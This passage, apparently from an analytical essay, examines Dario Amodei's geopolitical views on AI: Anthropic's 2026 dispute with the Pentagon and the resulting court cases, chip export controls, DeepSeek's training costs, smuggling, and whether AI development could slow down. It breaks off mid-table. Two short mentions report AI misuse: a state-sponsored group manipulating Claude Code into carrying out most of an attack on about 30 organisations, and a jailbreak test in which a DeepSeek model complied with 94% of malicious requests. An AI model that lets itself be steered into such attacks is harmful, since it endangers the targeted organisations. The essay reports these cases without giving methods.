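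Amodei sees no alternative. He wrote in January 2026 that democracies must match and outclass autocracies militarily, and that he was generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons. He doesn't think a stable balance would be enough, because several powers could each use AI to repress their own people, who would have no powerful AI with which to resist. This answers part of the objection from Current Affairs, since it gives him a reason to oppose AI-enabled autocracy even where it threatens nobody abroad. But it doesn't make a rival more willing to yield. The five defences he lists in that essay no longer include an offer to share AI's benefits with former adversaries, so the strategy is closer to containment than to a bargain.

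### Limits on how democracies may use AI

The entente also concentrates great power in the governments that lead it. In January 2026 Amodei ranked democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he worried might seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. Repression has always needed many people, some of whom refuse, but a handful of officials could operate an AI-run drone army or surveillance system without anyone else's cooperation. He compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which the body needs but which can turn against it.

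Amodei says democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own people entirely illegitimate. Fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy are harder cases, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. For these he wants great caution and safeguards, perhaps including oversight by branches of government other than the executive. He also hopes that democracies can use their restraint to build an international taboo, and suggests treating the worst abuses as crimes against humanity.

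Existing law may not enforce even the clearest of these limits. Amodei gives the example of a US government that records every conversation in public. This would probably be constitutional, and until recently the recordings would have been of little use because nobody could have sorted through them. AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent this. Current Affairs argued that it was perverse to explain how dangerous such powers were while helping to give them to "the world's most lethal military machine".

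### The Pentagon dispute of 2026

When Amodei published these limits, Anthropic was already negotiating over two of them with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

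In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that the law had not anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government cited national security and rejected any restrictions, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

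On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If he refused, Hegseth said, the department would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on the 26th, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide that kind of access. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Congress had created the power to make such designations in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage by an adversary, and the Pentagon's instructions at the time referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups.

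The government made two arguments. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that its insistence on terms stricter than the law had increased the risk. On who should decide, Trump and Hegseth said that the president, not a technology company, commands the armed forces. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a more measured version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He wrote that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military faces serious uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

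Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief that it had to fight in two courts because Hegseth had invoked two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Michael also undermined the government's claim when he emailed Amodei about the contract on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say "I think we are very close here". The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but held that it could not impose much wider penalties on a company for criticising it.

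The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The judges found, by two votes to one, that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The hearing in May may help explain why judges saw the company so differently. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, as saying that AI three months from now would be "totally different" from today's. Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, but that is less reassuring if the Pentagon will soon need another one from Anthropic. The Pentagon and its cloud providers do, however, test each new model before using it. Judge Karen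 Henderson, who dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse judged that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

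Pentagon officials were demanding the freedom to do anything lawful. The dispute doesn't show that they planned to spy on Americans or to let AI choose its own targets, and there is a good democratic argument that elected leaders should set military policy. Amodei himself said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he had warned in January that the law might permit abuses that AI had recently made practical, and the government of the leading democracy would not rule them out by contract. It then tried to punish the company that asked it to. This is substantial evidence against assuming that a democracy with the best AI will limit itself.

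The courts provide some evidence on the other side. An independent judge overturned measures the president had ordered, which is hard to imagine in China. However, federal agencies had begun dropping Claude within hours of Trump's order, and her ruling came six months after the ban. The appeals court has left a similar designation in place.

Anthropic's refusal also had a limited effect on what the government could do. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Even while Anthropic's restrictions were in force, they were only contractual promises, because the company could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of blocking prohibited uses. The kind of law Amodei had said he would support would bind the government whichever company supplied the AI.

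## January 2025 onward, the case for chip export controls

Denying advanced chips to China was already American policy when Amodei made it part of his plan for a coalition of democracies. The first Trump administration restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines to China, and in October 2022 the Biden administration issued much broader controls that also covered advanced AI chips. The government has been closing loopholes since then, as Amodei explained to ChinaTalk in February 2025. The 2022 rule limited the combination of a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, responded with the H800, a version of its standard H100 with slower connections. Chinese companies bought H800s legally until the government tightened the rule in October 2023. By then, developers had found ways to train models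 despite the slow connections. Nvidia also made a chip for China called the H20, which is poor at training models but good at running finished ones.

### DeepSeek's cheap model

In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American ones on some tasks. DeepSeek reported that the training run for V3 had cost about $6 million. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, and some people concluded that restricting chips was pointless if good models were so cheap. Amodei argued the opposite in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, starting from three processes that drive AI progress.

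Amodei first illustrates scaling by supposing that a model costing $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, one costing $10 million 40%, and one costing $100 million 60%.

Researchers also keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. On the same invented numbers, a discovery that doubles efficiency would let a company reach 40% for $5 million. But companies usually put the savings into a smarter model, because it is worth so much to them. A company that still spends $10 million gets what $20 million used to buy, or about 46%. Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, compared with his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold.

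Occasionally developers find a new kind of training to scale up. Until 2023 they mostly scaled up pretraining. In 2024 they turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems in mathematics or programming, so that it learns to reason step by step. Companies were spending so little on this that raising the amount from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. DeepSeek made R1 by adding reinforcement learning to V3. Amodei thought several companies could cheaply match one another's models at that point, but would no longer be able to once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on this training.

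He was more impressed by V3, which he credited with real engineering innovations. One made better use of the memory in which a model stores the text it has already processed. Another improved a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text.

### The cost arithmetic

Amodei compared the $6 million training run for DeepSeek's V3 with the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's". Commentators had compared the $6 million with the billions that American companies spend, but those billions also cover research, failed attempts and models still in development.

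If efficiency improves fourfold a year, a company can match a year-old model for a quarter of the price. Amodei also judged that V3 was worse than the American models by a factor of about two on the scaling curve, meaning that it performed like a model trained with half as much compute. Multiplying the two factors, a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as its year-old American rivals. If Sonnet cost $48 million, an eighth of that is $6 million, which is what DeepSeek spent. If Sonnet cost $30 million, an eighth is $3.75 million, and DeepSeek spent more than the trend implies. Amodei therefore concluded that the company was "on-trend at best".

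That is slightly harsh, because the essay's own dates put Sonnet's training seven to ten months before V3's, not a full year. Over that time, a fourfold annual improvement cuts costs by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, so the expected saving falls from eightfold to between 4.5 and 6.3. If Sonnet cost $30 million, the trend predicts a cost of $4.7 million to $6.7 million for V3, which matches its actual cost. If Sonnet cost $50 million, the trend predicts $7.9 million to $11.1 million, and DeepSeek did better than expected. Amodei's main conclusion, that V3 did not overturn the economics of AI, holds across this range. Whether DeepSeek slightly beat the trend depends on Sonnet's exact cost, which he didn't disclose, and on two of his own rough guesses.

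DeepSeek wasn't short of chips either. Analysts reported that it had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the major American companies had only two or three times as many. They were a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. He told ChinaTalk that about 10,000 were reportedly H100s, and that DeepSeek must have obtained these by smuggling or through a shell company in another country, because the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell them to China. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with export controls.

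### Why cheaper training makes chips matter more

Amodei expected American and Chinese developers to adopt DeepSeek's techniques and use them to train better models for the same money or more. He argued that since everyone could copy the techniques, whoever had the most chips would have the best model. DeepSeek had also shown that China had engineers who could make full use of any chips they got. Amodei thought efficiency gains were no reason to relax the controls, because a chip that does four times as much useful work is four times as valuable to a rival.

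This works if the goal is to have the best model in the world. It works less well for abilities that become dangerous at some fixed level, because controls can only delay the point when falling costs let a country with fewer chips reach that level. For example, an AI that searches citizens' conversations for signs of disloyalty might not need to be the best available. One of Amodei's main reasons for fearing Chinese AI is its use for repression inside China, and a US lead of a year or two would do little to prevent that once somewhat older models were good enough.

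### One country with millions of chips, or two

Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. At about $20,000 each, the price implied by DeepSeek's stock of chips, a million would cost $20 billion. He was certain that several American companies would have enough chips by 2026 or 2027. He said China might or might not, and described what he expected to happen in each case.

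Amodei predicted a "bipolar world" if China gets millions of chips, with both the United States and China having powerful AI and making extremely fast scientific advances. He didn't expect this to stay balanced, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take a commanding lead in everything. If China can't get the chips, he predicted a "unipolar world" where only the United States and its allies have powerful AI. He was unsure how long that world would last, but thought recursive self-improvement might make a temporary lead durable. He wrote that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

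Amodei was confident that export controls could work at a large scale. A company can hide $1 billion of trade, as DeepSeek's suppliers may have done, but he thought $10 billion would be hard to hide and $100 billion harder still, and that a million chips might also be physically difficult to smuggle. He stressed that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

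### From chips to customers

Amodei told ChinaTalk that he thought the United States could achieve a lead of at most two years over China, and that it should aim for all of it, partly so that developers could spend some of that time on safety. He wanted to maintain the lead as much as possible by holding China back rather than by speeding up American development, because speeding up leaves less time to be careful. He also recommended banning exports of the H20 chip to China. The government did so in April 2025 but reversed the ban that summer.

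At the time, Amodei was less worried about Chinese companies renting American chips in foreign data centres. A supplier can cut off a customer immediately, whereas a company that owns chips can keep training new models. He still wanted governments to stop such rentals, at least on a large scale, before AI became too powerful.

In the same interview, Amodei suggested that China could share in AI's benefits if an American company rented out its model for drug development or energy research and blocked requests about hydrogen bombs or how to find nuclear submarines. Anthropic later chose a much blunter rule. It already refused to serve users in China, and in September 2025 it also banned companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are in China. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, explained the ban to a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American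 AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). He said that Chinese companies had been using subsidiaries in other countries to get access to American models, and that Chinese law could still compel them to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services.

A Chinese-owned company searching for a cancer drug therefore can't rent Claude, even from Singapore. Chhabra said that Anthropic regretted the effect on well-intentioned entrepreneurs, whom he called victims of the Party's system. To show how hard it is to block only the harmful uses, he cited an attack on about 30 organisations that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The episode supports a strict rule, but it also means the sharing of benefits Amodei described remains an idea for the future.

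In December 2025, Chhabra most wanted the senators to remember that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. He said that China had a formidable pool of talent and matched or surpassed the United States in electricity. It had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure. Its one serious weakness was chips. Making the best chips in quantity requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print very fine circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and export restrictions prevent it from selling them to China. Chhabra considered such machines the most durable source of American leverage, since smugglers can move finished chips but would struggle to assemble a whole factory. He asked the government not to allow sales to China of the H200,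 a chip close in performance to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

### The H200 and North Korea

The Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell H200s to China anyway. Amodei, who was at Davos at the time, in January 2026, condemned the decision in an interview quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). "I think this is crazy," he said. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea."

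According to Lawfare, the new rule required exporters to certify that their Chinese customers checked who was using the chips, to keep them from the military, and it capped sales to China of each chip at half of its sales in the United States. That cap would still let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent. This is about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, so using the full quota would roughly triple China's supply of new chips for the year. It is also 18 times the number of chips that DeepSeek reportedly had in January 2025, and not far below the "millions" that Amodei thought would create a bipolar world. According to Lawfare, it would be enough to train models at least as good as the best American ones of the time.

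The comparison with North Korea fits in one way, because the sale is hard to undo. A buyer keeps the chips and can go on training models with them. The comparison is misleading in other ways. A nuclear weapon is ready to use and has no civilian purpose, while most AI chips run ordinary commercial services, and a country has to use them to build a dangerous model before they threaten anyone. China also already had its own chips, laboratories and nuclear weapons. The government was deciding how quickly a capable rival could expand, so the number of chips is the important part of the argument.

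Amodei took his case to Congress the next month. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reports that he met Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on 10 February. She then announced that she and the Republican Jim Banks would introduce a bill to ban the sale of certain AI chips to China. In the House, the Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress the final decision on such exports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*.

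### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's fullest statement of the case is *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May. It describes two futures. In the first, the United States has closed the loopholes, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. When an American company makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set the rules for AI. In the second, Congress and the government have done nothing more, and Chinese models are "only a few months behind". China gains the advantage by putting slightly weaker models to use faster, at home and abroad.

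The company expects AI to be more dangerous in general if Chinese developers are close behind, because American developers will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments will hesitate to regulate. The company also thinks a large lead would make China more willing to cooperate on safety, though the paper offers little evidence for this.

There is better evidence that Chinese developers currently take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Amodei had earlier told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model did worse than almost any other on Anthropic's tests for bioweapons information.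 These tests measure protection against misuse and are weaker evidence of whether a Chinese company would be more likely to lose control of a powerful model.

Anthropic points to three workarounds to explain why Chinese models are so close to American ones despite the controls. Companies smuggle chips into China, and American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Companies also rent chips abroad. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover sales of chips but not remote use. The third workaround is distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one, which companies obtain through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In January 2025, Amodei declined to take a position on distillation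 and attributed DeepSeek's success to talent.

This account makes the controls hard to judge by results, because Chinese models falling behind would show that the controls work, while Chinese models keeping up would show only that they have leaks. Anthropic calls the policy "incredibly successful" and also says it has let China's AI companies follow closely. Both could be true, since China might have caught up entirely without controls. A better test is whether Chinese developers find chips scarce, and several say they do. An executive at one of China's large cloud companies called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

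### Smuggling and the chip bills

Chip smuggling appears to have been larger than Amodei predicted. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips had reached China through grey markets since 2022, although these chips were deliberately weakened. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, had also allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology appeared to have reached China.

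*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips were smuggled. It comes from SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm whose figures Amodei had used for DeepSeek. If each chip, with the equipment around it, draws one to two kilowatts, that is between 750,000 and 1.5 million chips, worth at least $15 billion at the price of DeepSeek's chips. Amodei had thought even $10 billion would be hard to hide. He did specify "well-enforced" controls, so one can blame the enforcement rather than the idea. But he had also expected the size of the trade to expose smugglers, and apparently it didn't for a long time.

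By September 2026 Congress was considering three bills as additions to the annual defence bill, which it passes every year. Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, explains what each would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would make the Commerce Department notify Congress, and wait through a review period of 18 months, before it could approve sales of sensitive chips to adversaries.
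- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips, to expose smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

Anthropic supported all three bills. It resigned from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, because the council urged Congress to drop them. The council argued that the bills would weaken American companies in world markets and called 18 months "an eternity".

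A scandal then helped the bills. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as seeing "a developing consensus" for limits. By then, lawmakers were also promoting a fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, against renting chips abroad. In his essay at the end of that month, Amodei again listed "holding the line on export controls" as part of his plan, alongside cooperation with China on safety.

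Huang had returned to Nvidia by 3 December, when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Senators pressed him on how many chips had gone to China and by what route, McGuire (2026) notes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, supported stronger restrictions for the first time that day. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the sponsors had needed only Scott's approval to attach three chip bills to the defence package. The package would keep Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months. H200 sales, which Amodei had compared to arming North Korea, would remain legal if the government approved them case by case.

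### Would controls make China self-reliant?

Huang thinks the restrictions help China's chip industry. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his argument that licensed sales preserve American influence, while a ban could give Huawei a protected market. Without American competitors in China, Huawei would have guaranteed customers and money to invest in better chips, which it could later sell worldwide. Nvidia would lose a great deal of revenue under a ban, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* quotes a similar point from President Trump, who warned in July 2025 against forcing America's partners "into a rival technology". Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), published by a Chinese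 state newspaper, quotes Chinese commentators who also think American pressure could speed up the switch to domestic chips.

The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a broader case against the policy. It estimates the cost to chip companies in America and allied countries at hundreds of billions of dollars, and adds the damage from China's retaliatory limits on rare earths and other minerals. It also argues that worldwide safety rules are impossible without China, and that treating China as an enemy in AI has blocked them. Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". The essay describes China's leading AI developers as civilian companies with few or no military links. Anthropic disputes that this matters much, because the Chinese military already buys commercial models and has used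 DeepSeek's to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

Some critics want narrower controls. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* favours controls limited to clear security threats and backed by evidence, and more domestic chip production. Amodei agrees that controls should be targeted, and sees no reason to ban games consoles, for instance. But he regards almost any chip that is good for AI as a security threat, so he and these critics can share that principle and still disagree about which chips to control.

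Anthropic replies that China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, under plans such as Made in China 2025, and would continue whatever the United States sold it. This weakens Huang's argument but doesn't refute it. A government committed to self-reliance will support Huawei anyway, but Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia's chips have less reason to use inferior domestic ones and help improve them.

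Much of this disagreement is about timing. Amodei accepts that China will probably catch up on chips in 10 to 15 years, or between 2035 and 2040 counting from early 2025. He calls this "almost irrelevant" because he expects the critical period to be over by 2030. If he is right, weakening China now is worth strengthening Huawei later. But if the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert is right about 2050, China would have its own advanced chips a decade or more before they mattered most, and the United States would have given up its influence over the Chinese market for little benefit.

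### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the American lead measure different things, and the most favourable ones count chips rather than compare models.

| Date | Source | What it compares | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei | DeepSeek-V3 and the American models it nearly matched | 7 to 10 months |
| December 2025 | Chhabra | The best American and Chinese chips | American chips about 4 times as capable |
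| December 2025 | Chhabra | Numbers of chips produced | Probably about 100 times as many of American design |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | The best American and Chinese models | "at least several months" |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Total computing power of Huawei's and Nvidia's output | Huawei at 4% of Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Compute available to each country if the US tightens controls | About 11 times as much in the United States |

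The production estimates are far apart. Chhabra's two figures imply that American-designed chips have about 400 times the total computing power of China's. Huawei's 4% implies that Nvidia alone produces 25 times as much as Huawei. The companies and years differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Neither comparison includes the chips that China has imported, smuggled or rented, so the elevenfold figure is the most useful for predicting what Chinese developers can train. But it describes a future with tighter controls, so the present advantage is presumably smaller.

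A rough calculation can convert an advantage in compute into a lead in months. If Chinese developers have an eleventh of America's compute and rely only on efficiency gains of fourfold a year, they will need about 21 months to match today's American models. If their compute also grows tenfold a year, the rate at which Amodei said spending on leading models was rising in early 2025, they will need only about eight. These results are crude because they treat each country's compute as if it all went into a single model, but eight months is close to the lag he estimated for DeepSeek. The faster the whole field advances, the shorter the lead a given advantage in chips provides. At the higher rate, America would need 40 times China's compute to keep a steady lead of 12 months, and 1,600 times to keep one of 24 months, Anthropic's upper target. More chips alone are therefore unlikely to produce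 the lead Anthropic wants unless China's supply grows much more slowly.

How far the United States could slow down depends most on its lead in models. The estimate of "at least several months" comes from Anthropic, which is campaigning for controls and admits that such estimates are uncertain. The estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened since January 2025, and it is uncomfortably close to the "few months" in Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028. If the lead is six months and Chinese companies keep their pace, a six-month slowdown by American companies alone would use it up.

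Anthropic says that Chinese developers stay close to American companies partly by distilling American models and using them for their own research. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and might not keep their current pace, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how much of their progress depends on copying. Anthropic also demands that the government stop distillation. That would make American models harder to copy, but it would also remove one reason why China might slow down if the United States did.

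## January 2026, a wish for slower progress and its conditions

Early in 2025, Amodei suggested that American developers could use part of their lead over China to work on safety. In January 2026, he said he would like several more years before powerful AI arrived, and explained why he thought companies couldn't simply choose to slow down.

### The exchange at Davos

The idea of slowing down came up on Amodei's Davos panel with Demis Hassabis, which Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, chaired. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, she asked Hassabis whether a public backlash might lead governments to do something stupid about AI. He thought it might, and said competition between companies and between the United States and China was a further difficulty. He wanted countries to agree on measures such as minimum safety standards for releasing AI. He added that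 it might be good to have a "slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting, even my timelines", so that society could get the change right, but that this would require some coordination. Amodei replied, "I prefer your timelines. I'll concede."

Hassabis had put artificial general intelligence five to ten years away, while Amodei thought one to two years was possible. A few minutes later, Amodei said, "I wish we had five to 10 years." He acknowledged that Hassabis might be right about the date, but asked the audience to assume that he wasn't. He then raised the question of why the companies couldn't slow down to Hassabis's timeline.

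Minton Beddoes said, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei answered that they couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the competition would be "between me and Demis" rather than between two countries, and that he was very confident the two of them could work it out.

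Amodei's wish was bigger than the relaxed tone suggests. Hassabis wanted a slightly slower pace, while Amodei wished AI would take five times as long as he expected, adding three to nine years. But he was only stating a preference, and he didn't offer to slow Anthropic down or propose talks with anyone.

Neither man disputed that more time would make AI safer. Hassabis called the technical safety problem very tractable if the best minds had time to work on it together, but much harder if separate projects raced one another. Amodei said something could go wrong if everybody went so fast that there were no guardrails. But neither could slow the pace of development by himself.

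### If the chip sales stopped

A ban on chip sales would have slowed China only gradually, because Chinese companies would have kept the chips they already owned and their other sources of supply. A developer several months behind when sales ended would have fallen further behind over the next year or two, as American companies installed newer chips in larger numbers. Amodei thought powerful AI might arrive in that same period, so much of the extra time gained from a ban could have come too late.

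Even without China, the race would not have been between only two people. OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were also building large models, and Minton Beddoes had mentioned earlier in the conversation that OpenAI had declared a "code red" as Google caught up. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, from June 2026, quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa as seeing "zero chance" of a slowdown even with China left out of it, because "Elon Musk would never slow down". Giansiracusa may be wrong about Musk, but if the two most safety-minded companies agreed to slow down, any company that didn't join them would gain on both.

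Amodei seems to have known this. In an essay published the following week, he wrote that some AI companies had shown "disturbing negligence" about the sexualisation of children in their current models, which made him doubt that they would deal properly with the risk of losing control of later ones. He concluded that legislation was the only solution. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with being very confident that the companies could settle the matter themselves.

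More generously, he may have been using himself and Hassabis as shorthand for companies that democratic governments can regulate. Congress can regulate xAI but not DeepSeek. If so, the remark is roughly right, provided that China is far enough behind. Ending chip sales would turn a problem between hostile states into one that Congress could solve.

### The argument of *The Adolescence of Technology*

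Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates the essay to Monday 26 January, and recommends it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Most of it describes particular dangers and the defences against them. The argument about pace takes up only a few paragraphs near the end, where Amodei concedes that taking time to build AI safely is in "genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead. He then calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". His reasoning runs as follows:

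1. The formula for powerful AI is very simple. It needs little more than the right data and enough computation.
2. If one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast.
3. If all companies in democracies stopped or slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going.
4. Nobody could convince those countries to stop, because AI has such great economic and military value and there is no meaningful way to enforce a deal.
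5. Democracies must not fall behind authoritarian countries.
6. Democracies therefore cannot stop or substantially slow down.
7. They can, however, deny authoritarian countries the chips and chipmaking equipment they need, which would delay them by a few years.
8. Democracies can "spend" some of this buffer on building AI more carefully, and still win comfortably.
9. Industry standards and regulation can handle the race between companies inside the democracies.
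10. A "slight moderation" in the pace of AI is therefore possible.

Whether democracies can slow down substantially depends on how far behind their rivals are, not only on whether those rivals would keep going. If authoritarian countries are L months behind, and democracies need a margin of M months to be comfortable, democracies can delay by L minus M months. A lead of six months and a margin of six leave no room to slow down, while a lead of 24 months and a margin of 12 allow a delay of a year. Amodei relies on this arithmetic when he talks about a buffer, but he doesn't say how large a margin he wants, so readers can't tell how much of a slowdown he means by "slight moderation".

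The slowdown would certainly be smaller than the one he wished for at Davos. He had told ChinaTalk a year earlier that the United States could get at most two years ahead of China. If democracies kept one of those years as a lead and used the other to slow down, AI that was one to two years away would arrive in two to three. Using both years would put it three to four years away and leave no lead. In a footnote to the essay, he says that chip controls can't delay autocracies by more than a few years, because after that they will make their own chips. His plan could therefore have achieved part of the slowdown he wanted, but it was unlikely to delay AI enough to match Hassabis's timeline.

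The simplicity of the formula is a weaker argument than it looks. If anyone with enough data and computation can build powerful AI, one careful company can't prevent it by abstaining, but whoever controls the supply of computation controls the pace. Very few firms can make the best chips. Amodei relies on this when he proposes denying chips to China, but ignores it when he says that nothing could enforce a deal. Enforcing a deal does differ from blocking exports, because a government can refuse to export chips without anybody's permission, while checking what a foreign data centre is doing takes inspectors or technical monitoring that the other government accepts. Still, the chip supply chain is narrow enough to block, so it is a reasonable place to start looking for a way to enforce a deal.

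He also writes that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, or perhaps when it first controlled fire. Even if that is true, powerful AI could arrive in 2027 or in 2036, and he and Hassabis had been discussing that difference in pace.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that nobody could get authoritarian countries to agree. Amodei says, "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop." He gives reasons but doesn't point to any negotiation that failed. His evidence from recent years is about American politicians, who had largely rejected even export controls and light regulation because there was so much money to be made. That evidence counts against his own proposal as much as against a slowdown. He kept campaigning for chip controls after the government turned him down, so rejection at home can't be his reason for giving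 up on a policy.

He also assumes, without saying so, that a few months or years of extra care would be enough. *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent* includes a March 2025 reconstruction of Anthropic's worldview by Raemon, a writer on AI safety. In this account, the company thinks that aligning very capable AI is probably not that hard, and that misuse by totalitarian regimes or rogue actors is reasonably likely by default. Someone who holds both beliefs will accept a short buffer to keep the lead, but anyone who thinks alignment is very hard will see little point in a buffer that runs out before researchers have finished.

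### What he wanted and what was missing

Amodei wished that powerful AI would take five to ten years to arrive. He thought companies could move towards that timeline only if their authoritarian rivals also slowed down, willingly or not. In January 2026, he thought almost none of the conditions had been met.

| Condition | What Amodei said about it | Whether he thought it was met |
|---|---|---|
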